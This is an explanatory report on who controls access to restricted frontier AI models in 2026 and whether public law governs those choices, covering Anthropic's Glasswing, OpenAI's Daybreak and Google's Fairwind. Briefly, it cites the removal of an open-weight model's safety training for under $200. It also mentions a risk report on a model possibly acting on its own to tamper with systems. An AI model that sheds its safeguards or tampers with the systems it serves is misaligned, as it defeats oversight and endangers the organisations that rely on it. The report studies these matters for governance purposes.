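# Who decides access to restricted frontier AI models, and which laws reach the decision

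## What a restricted release is, and what public law would ask of it

A restricted release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available only to users whom its developer, or a government, has selected. In the best-known case, in April 2026, the US developer Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and gave a small number of organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. According to *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a Just Security commentary from the same month, the model could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The decision about who may use such a model affects many people and organisations that take no part in it, including the hospitals and banks that run the flawed software. Lawyers and policy groups have since argued over who should make that decision and what law, if any, governs it.

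### Models, weights and remote access

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation. Defining frontier AI this way keeps the definition current as the technology changes but gives lawyers no measurable threshold to apply, and regulators have often used the amount of training computation as a stand-in.

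Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can share a model by handing over the file, or it can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares the second option, called remote access, to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

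A developer that offers a model through remote access can make users log in, cap the number of requests, watch for abuse, change the rules and cut people off. It gives up these controls if it publishes the weights. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The developer also can't withdraw the weights later, because copies stay in circulation, which is why Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible.

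Between total secrecy and published weights there are several intermediate options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and perhaps only a few of its own staff know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen began this way, though Google announced it publicly.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps over a period of time.
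- Hosted: people type requests into the developer's own website or app, as with ChatGPT.
- Cloud or API access: other companies' software can call the model through an application programming interface (API), so that they can build products on it.
- Downloadable: users get the weights, though not necessarily the training data.
- Fully open: everything is available, including data, code and documentation. The language model BLOOM, which over a thousand researchers built together, is an example.

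For the options in the middle of this list, the developer also chooses whether to open the same website or API to anybody or only to people it has approved. Solaiman calls this choice gating. Since April 2026, "restricted release" has mostly meant gated remote access. Gated downloads also exist, but they leak easily because an approved user can pass the file to an unapproved one.

A single model may also pass through several levels on its way to the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that seven developers publish the stages of a model's release. These stages can start with internal use, continue with trusted outside testers and trials in particular products or countries, and end with general availability.

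### Selective release before 2026

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019, when it built four versions of a text generator called GPT-2 but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of them OpenAI staff, attribute the delay to fear that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. In the meantime, four research partners, Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the model under terms that OpenAI negotiated with each of them. OpenAI reported minimal evidence of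 misuse. It also found that such a restriction can be short-lived, because students at two universities replicated GPT-2 on their own and one group published the result.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral third party, perhaps a "staged release board", choose the early users. One reason was that an auditor who gets access from the developer may seem at risk of losing it if it publishes unflattering results. Shevlane then developed a theory of selective release called structured access. It requires controls on who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and copying, which stop users from removing the controls on use. GPT-2 did not qualify, because OpenAI had released the files one at a time, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. GPT-3 did qualify, because approved users could reach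 it only through OpenAI's servers.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers. He replied that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to do as they like with it, which is different from giving them a say in the common rules. He added that governments or civil society bodies could set the standards for who gets which capabilities. This second reply depends on somebody setting those standards, and a year later Solaiman found that release decisions were still largely left to the organisations that developed the systems.

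Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, described "model access governance" as deciding which groups should get what style of access to which parts of a model. They urged companies to publish criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing a model at all. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applied the idea to computer security, where the aim is to equip defenders before attackers. It graded a developer's options as promoting access, managing it or denying it by default. Under the strictest option, only developers serving the highest-priority sectors would get a model early. So most of the vocabulary for a programme like Glasswing existed before Anthropic announced it.

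### Production, allocation and deployment

Talk of "releasing a model" runs together decisions that the law might treat quite differently. Three are worth keeping apart.

Production means building a capability and using it in-house. A company makes a production decision when it uses an unreleased model for its own research, and that decision matters even if no customer ever uses the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, and that this use currently faces limited external oversight.

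Allocation is choosing who else may use the capability. Anthropic would be allocating if it admitted one operator of critical infrastructure to Mythos and turned down another.

Deployment means putting the capability into use, up to general release. In June 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with added safeguards, generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient and had given access to only a handful of organisations.

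The stages can overlap. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the two models share a base model. Fable 5 went on general release with conservative guardrails, while Mythos 5, which drops some of those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, stayed with select partners. Anthropic had therefore produced one base model, deployed one version of it and allocated another. A law that covered only "placing a model on the market" could apply to the public version without addressing who got the less restricted one. Toh and Jain similarly distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability. They observe that existing rules deal mainly with what developers must do as capability rises and contain little about who downstream may have it.

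### The claim that no law directs the choice

In its strongest form, the claim is that a company makes the decisive choice at each of the three stages, and no statute directs that choice. The company decides whether to build a dangerous capability and how to use it internally. It decides which outsiders get access, on what terms and for how long. It also decides whether and when the public gets access. Many laws apply to the company, as they do to any business, but none prescribes these decisions.

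Just Security wrote in April 2026 that no regulator had the authority to make Anthropic hold Mythos back, and that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* asked who is supposed to decide who gets such a model, and found that Anthropic had designed Glasswing to leave that decision to itself. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?*, a think-tank commentary, said the company was in practice "behaving like a regulator" because it set the terms of disclosure, access and deployment. Outside evaluators lack this authority too, and *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes them as able to look and to warn, but not to stop anything.

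The claim depends on what "directs" means. A law can require a company to publish information about a model, reduce the model's risks, wait for permission before releasing it, or give access to a user it has refused. These are very different degrees of control. Just Security acknowledges that the European Union and two US states already place binding duties on frontier developers, but objects that these duties let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The claim worth testing is that no legal rule could have changed the company's choice, since a single disclosure statute would refute a literal reading of "no law" without showing that the law controls that choice.

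The claim also dates from before the US government stepped in. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* lists restrictions on access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and a government-supervised rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, all from 2026. These events show that a company does not always make the final decision, but not that the decision has come under public law. Public law creates, limits and reviews public power, and officials can act without much of it. An official who blocks a release under no published standard has the same kind of discretion as the company did.

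### Five tests for a decision under public law

Administrative lawyers largely agree on what distinguishes a decision made under public law from a mere exercise of power. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) examines bodies that regulate across borders, often without a parliament or court above them. Its standards for holding them accountable are transparency, participation, reasoned decision, legality, and effective review of rules and decisions. This report uses these five standards as tests for release decisions, narrowing transparency to the publication of criteria.

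The table shows how an ordinary licensing decision, the approval of a new drug by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), passes these tests.

| Test | What it asks | Approval of a new drug in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a law give the decision-maker this power and set its limits? | The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the sale of a new drug without approval and gives the FDA power to grant or refuse it. |
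| Published criteria | Could an outsider read the standard beforehand? | The Act lists the grounds for refusal, including inadequate safety tests and a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. |
| Reasons | Does the decision-maker explain the particular decision? | The FDA writes to an unsuccessful applicant and describes the deficiencies it found. |
| A chance to be heard | Can those affected put their case before the decision is final? | The applicant can respond with new data and can ask for a hearing before a formal refusal. |
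| Independent review | Can a separate body overturn the decision? | The applicant can take a refusal to a federal court of appeals. |

The five tests assess how a decision is made, not whether it is good. An FDA approval can meet all five even if the drug later proves harmful. A company can also choose well without meeting any of them, and Just Security, despite its alarm, considered Anthropic's choices over Mythos reasonable.

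It also matters who is complaining. In drug approval, the applicant is the manufacturer, whose position resembles that of an AI developer waiting for a government's permission to release a model. When access is being allocated, the complainant may instead be a hospital or software firm that asked for a model and did not get it. A procedure that protects developers well may offer these organisations nothing, so the tests need to be applied separately to each kind of complainant.

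National law usually does not hold private companies to these tests. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that it typically treats private bodies with regulatory functions as clubs, which may choose their members, unless they exercise public power by explicit delegation. They cautiously suggest extending the field to some private bodies whose decisions matter across borders. The World Anti-Doping Agency, one of their examples, applies careful due process standards to athletes suspected of using banned substances, and the system ends in review by a court of arbitration for sport. So a private body can give reasons, hear the people affected and accept review. They warn, however, that describing power in administrative terms may help to legitimise whoever already holds it. An AI company that published its access criteria and set up an appeals panel would do better on four of the tests but still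 fail the first, because no legislature would have given it the job of deciding access.

Independent review is probably the hardest test to satisfy voluntarily, because it gives the final decision to someone other than the original decision-maker. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related distinction between answerability and accountability. A written record of who decided and why provides answerability, but it provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. In the GPT-2 release, a mild example, OpenAI explained the delay at length and even published a generic version of its partnership agreement, which goes some way toward meeting the tests of criteria and reasons. But a university that wanted the full model in the spring of 2019 and did not get it could not appeal to any outside body with the power to reverse OpenAI's choice.

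## How developers choose who gets a restricted model

A restricted release starts with tests of what the model can do. The developer compares the results with its own safety policy, decides whether to hold the model back, chooses the users and sets their terms. It may later add or remove users. Company staff make nearly all of these decisions, some of which are much more visible to outsiders than others. The main example here is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though OpenAI and Google now run their own programmes.

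### Tests and thresholds

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that launched the programme on 7 April, reports that in a few weeks of testing Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws that the makers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic published details of some flaws that the makers had already patched. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from a text, with which it can later prove that it had the details in April. Withholding the details protects people who still run the flawed software, but it also meant that outsiders could not check most of the evidence when Anthropic announced its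 decision.

Anthropic also published a partly redacted report on the risk that Mythos Preview might act on its own to manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems. It gave the redacted passages to its technical staff, including an internal "Stress-Testing Team", and promised them to some external reviewers. It asked both groups to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Test results restrict nothing until somebody decides which results matter. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in safety policies that they write themselves. OpenAI first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It rates a model's cybersecurity capability "Critical", the level above "High", if the model meets either of two conditions:

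- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them (code that turns a flaw into an attack), with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company came to that view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

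OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough to release the model.

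OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the test results and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. In August it had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing Astra, but the announcement gave them no veto.

### The decision to withhold Mythos

Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not trigger the restriction on Mythos. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third party's summary, describes a process in which test results and internal feedback go to a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the same summary, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of a separate judgement about cyber risk, which the policy did not require. Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its capabilities and safety tests, attributes the decision to the large increase in capabilities. A law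 that only obliged Anthropic to follow its own policy would therefore not have produced this restriction.

If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, argues that the company was late, because launch partners had the model well before 7 April. Anthropic's own announcement also says that many partners had already used the model for several weeks. The delay broke the policy only if private use by partners counts as a release. Anthropic treated 7 April as the date of deployment, a defensible reading that also suits the company. Anthropic wrote the policy and, at least at first, decides how to interpret it.

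### Glasswing's first 200 partners

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It had also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

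Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source. The announcement gave no way for anyone else to apply and did not explain why these 50 or so organisations came first. Over the next two months, organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and said more about its selection criteria than it had before. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries largely absent from the first group, such as power,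 water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

This criterion favours organisations whose software many others depend on, but an outsider could not have applied it. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic reached the 100 million estimate, list the new members or give the text of the security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Anthropic said that it had worked closely with the US government, among others, before the expansion, but did not describe what part officials played in choosing particular organisations.

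Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together the private and public sectors might eventually be the ideal place for this kind of work. Anthropic still continued to choose the members.

### From a partner list to an application form

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its base model with the restricted Mythos 5, so Anthropic was now restricting access to a version with fewer safeguards rather than to the underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles those requests instead. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to the older model. Members of Glasswing could upgrade to Mythos 5, from which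 Anthropic had removed some of these safeguards.

Later in June, a US export-control directive temporarily suspended all access to both models. By August, Anthropic was widening access again. It built Mythos 5's security capabilities into other companies' security products and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

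The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its top models to applicants through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers:

- Defense Access is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws. Organisations and individuals can both apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
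- Red Team Access is for authorised simulated attacks and for writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Organisations can have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target time.

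Every tier includes the newer Mythos models, so an individual researcher with a paid subscription and a verified identity can apply for a line of models that Anthropic had reserved for about 50 organisations six months earlier, although more of the safeguards stay on.

Applicants can also read much of the standard before they apply. For Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' security needs one of several kinds of proof, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can show that it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, advertises its services publicly and has done recent work. Anthropic warns that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

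Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, and Anthropic announced no conditions for the transfer. New applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Anthropic's choices in April and June, before it had published such criteria, therefore still affect who holds the highest tier.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

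OpenAI began using an application system earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported. The most permissive tier was by invitation only. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. The general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5% of these requests, or 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only through Daybreak Red, carried out 95.0%. Blue approval helps with much everyday defensive work, but almost all the added access to the most aggressive techniques comes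 with Red approval.

A company that wants access fills in a form, and an identity-checking firm called Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks", as its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* calls them, and announces its decision. It weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community, the same factors that its *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed in June. OpenAI could use the community factor to justify almost any choice between two honest applicants. It does state that a contract or purchase alone cannot guarantee access.

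Daybreak Red is open only to businesses, apart from some individuals who have it as an exception, for which there is no application route. Red users need a further approval from OpenAI to use GPT-6 Cyber. Published plans do not always predict who will get access. In September OpenAI said that a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced security work, followed by Daybreak Blue users. In late November Blue users still had Astra's standard safeguards unless their organisation also had Red approval.

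OpenAI has restricted a model outside cybersecurity as well, GPT-Rosalind, which is for research in the life sciences.

Google launched its counterpart, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, names three priority groups: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others build on. Members get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws. They apply through the staff who manage their Google Cloud account, which in practice means applying through a commercial relationship. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks applicants' security history and their "record of ethical operations". It does not define that phrase there, so applicants can hardly tell in advance whether they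 would pass.

Google has also restricted access to a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Only selected users could use it when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first in its index on 28 October 2026.

### Contract terms, security and monitoring

A successful applicant gets access under a contract. OpenAI publishes its terms with the application form, and the Japanese version, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, contains them in full. The customer promises that its answers are accurate and that it will report any material change. It may use the models only for approved defensive purposes and may not share or sell its access without OpenAI's written consent. If it misuses its login credentials in breach of these terms, it must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies do not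 have to cover these liabilities where the law forbids them to agree to do so.

Anthropic and Google also restrict how members share their access. Under Anthropic's programme, a security firm needs separate approval for each service in which it uses the models on behalf of clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers instruct the model directly. OpenAI has a partner programme for firms that want to build Daybreak into their products, and contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. The developers therefore decide which commercial security products can be built on their models, as well as which organisations can use the models to protect themselves.

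Vetting an organisation does not ensure that only its approved staff use a model, and there were press reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Much of the current rulebook concerns this kind of leak. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires organisations to attest that they:

- use a form of login that resists phishing;
- replace the keys with which their software reaches the model at least every seven days;
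- give staff company accounts and company-controlled devices;
- control outgoing network traffic;
- run background checks.

OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key and, by default, limits GPT-6 Cyber to internet addresses it has approved. Google requires its partners to allow only their security teams to use the model and to track who uses it.

The developers also watch how members use the models. Anthropic keeps members' data by default so that it can look for misuse, and people review the requests that its automated systems flag. It exempts some organisations from data retention for internal work. OpenAI's customers must arrange data retention separately from Daybreak access. Neither company presents these checks as complete protection. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that identity and use checks will not prevent all misuse, and that the company uses them alongside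 other safeguards.

### Refusal and withdrawal

The table shows the rules of each programme in late 2026, except that the Glasswing row describes how members joined between April and October.

| Programme | Who may apply | Stated criteria | Who decides | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Open-source maintainers, through a separate scheme; no general application route at launch | Critical software; from June, the harm that an attack on the organisation's code could do, plus security requirements | Anthropic, after discussions with the US government | None announced | Members are moving to Specialized Access |
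| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals for Defense Access only | Identity, type of work and security controls; proof of expertise or authority for higher tiers | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | None listed; a new application is possible after seven days | Open, with three tiers since 6 October |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Adults, enterprises and governments | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, contribution to cybersecurity | OpenAI | None listed; support staff cannot override a verification decision | Open, but not in every region |
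| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Businesses | The same factors, for advanced authorised work | OpenAI | None listed | Open; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program | Organisations, through a Google Cloud account team | Security history, ethical record, defensive or research use | Google | None listed | Open; more than 650 partners at launch |

Anthropic emails applicants its decision but does not promise reasons. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week, ideally with stronger evidence, and can keep using the public models in the meantime. Anthropic also decides the new application, so reapplying is not an independent review. If a person's OpenAI account remains ineligible after verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot reverse the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

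Two users have described their experiences with OpenAI's access checks on the company's forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher already in Anthropic's programme reported passing Persona's identity check, but OpenAI's system still said that the account was ineligible or that it could not verify the researcher's identity. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. These are individual accounts and may leave things out, but this one fits OpenAI's published rule.

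The other user lost access to Daybreak Blue after more than a month. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the user reports that support staff confirmed a technical fault was the cause and advised a new application, which the system then marked "ineligible". OpenAI has acknowledged that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual accounts, and has apologised. It told those affected to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

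Each company alone decides on other kinds of withdrawal, but Anthropic's published clause is narrower. Anthropic may reduce or end access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may take any step it considers necessary for the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business, including ending a customer's access without a refund. It can also require the customer to supply more documents or accept new restrictions to keep access. A hospital that had built its security work around one of these models could lose access under either clause, and neither programme's rules give it a right to be heard first.

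## What early access was worth, and who went without it

The rules for choosing who gets a restricted model matter only if access is worth having. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested this by comparing the software flaws disclosed by Project Glasswing's partners with those disclosed by firms that could not use Claude Mythos Preview. The partners' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms. The increase was smaller and less certain relative to other large firms.

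### The partners' gains

A disclosed software flaw normally gets a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs from January 2024 to October 2026, added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database, and assigned each flaw to the firms whose products it affected.

The group with access has 13 members: Anthropic, its eleven named launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group has 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms barred these firms from all its models throughout, so none could later join the group with access and make the comparison less clear.

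Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed. For firm i in month t, the equation is:

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × (Glasswing_i × Post_t) + ε_it

N is the number of flaws disclosed, α_i is the firm's usual level, δ_t is anything that affected all firms that month, and ε_it is the remaining variation. Glasswing × Post equals 1 for a partner once it has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of access. Before the launch, the average partner disclosed about 29 flaws a month and the average Chinese firm fewer than one, so the equation uses logarithms to compare proportional growth. The method is valid only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

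| Comparison | Period | Estimate of β (standard error) | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.784 (0.206) | about +120% |
| The same, without Anthropic | October 2025 to September 2026 | 0.862 (0.206) | about +137% |
| The same, allowing the partners their own growth trend | January 2024 to September 2026 | 0.687 (0.208) | about +99% |
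| The same, with a pretended launch a year early | October 2024 to September 2025 | −0.034 (0.102) | about −3% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | 0.339 (0.199) | about +40% |

The main estimate amounts to about 36 extra disclosures per partner per month. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 228% and may be too narrow, because only 13 firms had access. Mosk therefore ran a second test using only the differences among those 13 firms, and again found a clear effect (p = 0.002).

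The last row of the table is closer to the position of an American or European firm that Anthropic left out. Its interval runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 107%. The estimated effect may be smaller here partly because this comparison stops in May, before Anthropic widened the programme. The effect measured against the Chinese firms was also generally smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among Glasswing's unnamed first members, which would make the measured gap too small.

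Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The average partner published 32 flaws a month that its own staff had found, up from about 4. Mosk also checked whether the partners were merely clearing a backlog of old reports. The typical time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the flaws were newly discovered. Vendors fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before.

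It is less clear that early access prevented attacks. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms. The share fell mostly because the partners were now disclosing many flaws that no attacker was using. Mosk could rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, but exploitation is too rare to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

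Some of the benefit reached firms outside the programme. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software, also had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline may reflect a trend that began in 2025.

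The study's largest weakness is that Anthropic chose the partners. They are among the world's biggest software makers and have large security teams, so the estimates may not apply to a regional hospital or a small utility. Chinese firms also work under different disclosure rules, which require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign, however, that those rules or their enforcement changed around the launch. From June, the partners could also use newer Anthropic models that Chinese firms could not, so the results for later months may not be due to Mythos Preview alone.

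### What a count of flaws leaves out

Anthropic published a much larger number on 22 May. After one month, its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

A total like this has no baseline. The same teams might have found many of the flaws with a public model and the same effort. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it can be compared with an earlier one. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions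 contain different code.

An outsider also can't tell from the total how many of the flaws were as serious as they first looked. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the scan found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them initially rated in the top two severity categories. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% of the flaws they checked were real, but only 62%, roughly 1,090, were as severe as first rated. The partners' own findings may have proved more or less accurate.

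The count is also weak evidence of how much safer anybody became. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra public disclosures a month across all 13 firms, far below 10,000. Mosk takes the difference as a sign that most of the flaws were still waiting for a fix or publication. If so, the study understates how much the partners found, but those flaws were still open to attack.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have had the most trouble keeping up. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. By early November it had listed 37,966 findings, made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company that has followed Anthropic's public records. These records appear to cover Anthropic's own open-source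 scans, so they do not contradict the partners' figure of 10,000. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches.

Some reports also waste the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic has said its own checking is limited by how many findings people can review. Access to a model is therefore worth most to organisations that already have the staff to act on its findings.

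### Who got in and who did not

The table gives the admissions that Anthropic, the organisations themselves or news reports made public.

| When | Who had access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Many of the launch partners, before the public announcement |
| 7 April | The rest of Glasswing's first 50 or so partners |
| By 13 April | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its test results that day |
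| 19 May | IBM |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, most of them unnamed |
| Early June | NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the Financial Times |

Britain's AISI was testing Mythos within a week of the launch, while the first report that the EU's agency had access came almost two months later. But testing a model is different from using it for defence. AISI could warn the British government about what Mythos might do, but its tests did not repair the software of British banks or hospitals.

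Even in the United States, most of the organisations officials worried about were not on the published list. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest banks about the model in April, yet JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Mosk's second comparison group includes five other large banks.

Chinese and Russian companies are the only ones known to have had no way to get access. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country. In September 2025, seven months before the launch, it extended the ban to companies with majority owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. Mosk observes that this rule works much like an export control, although a private company wrote it.

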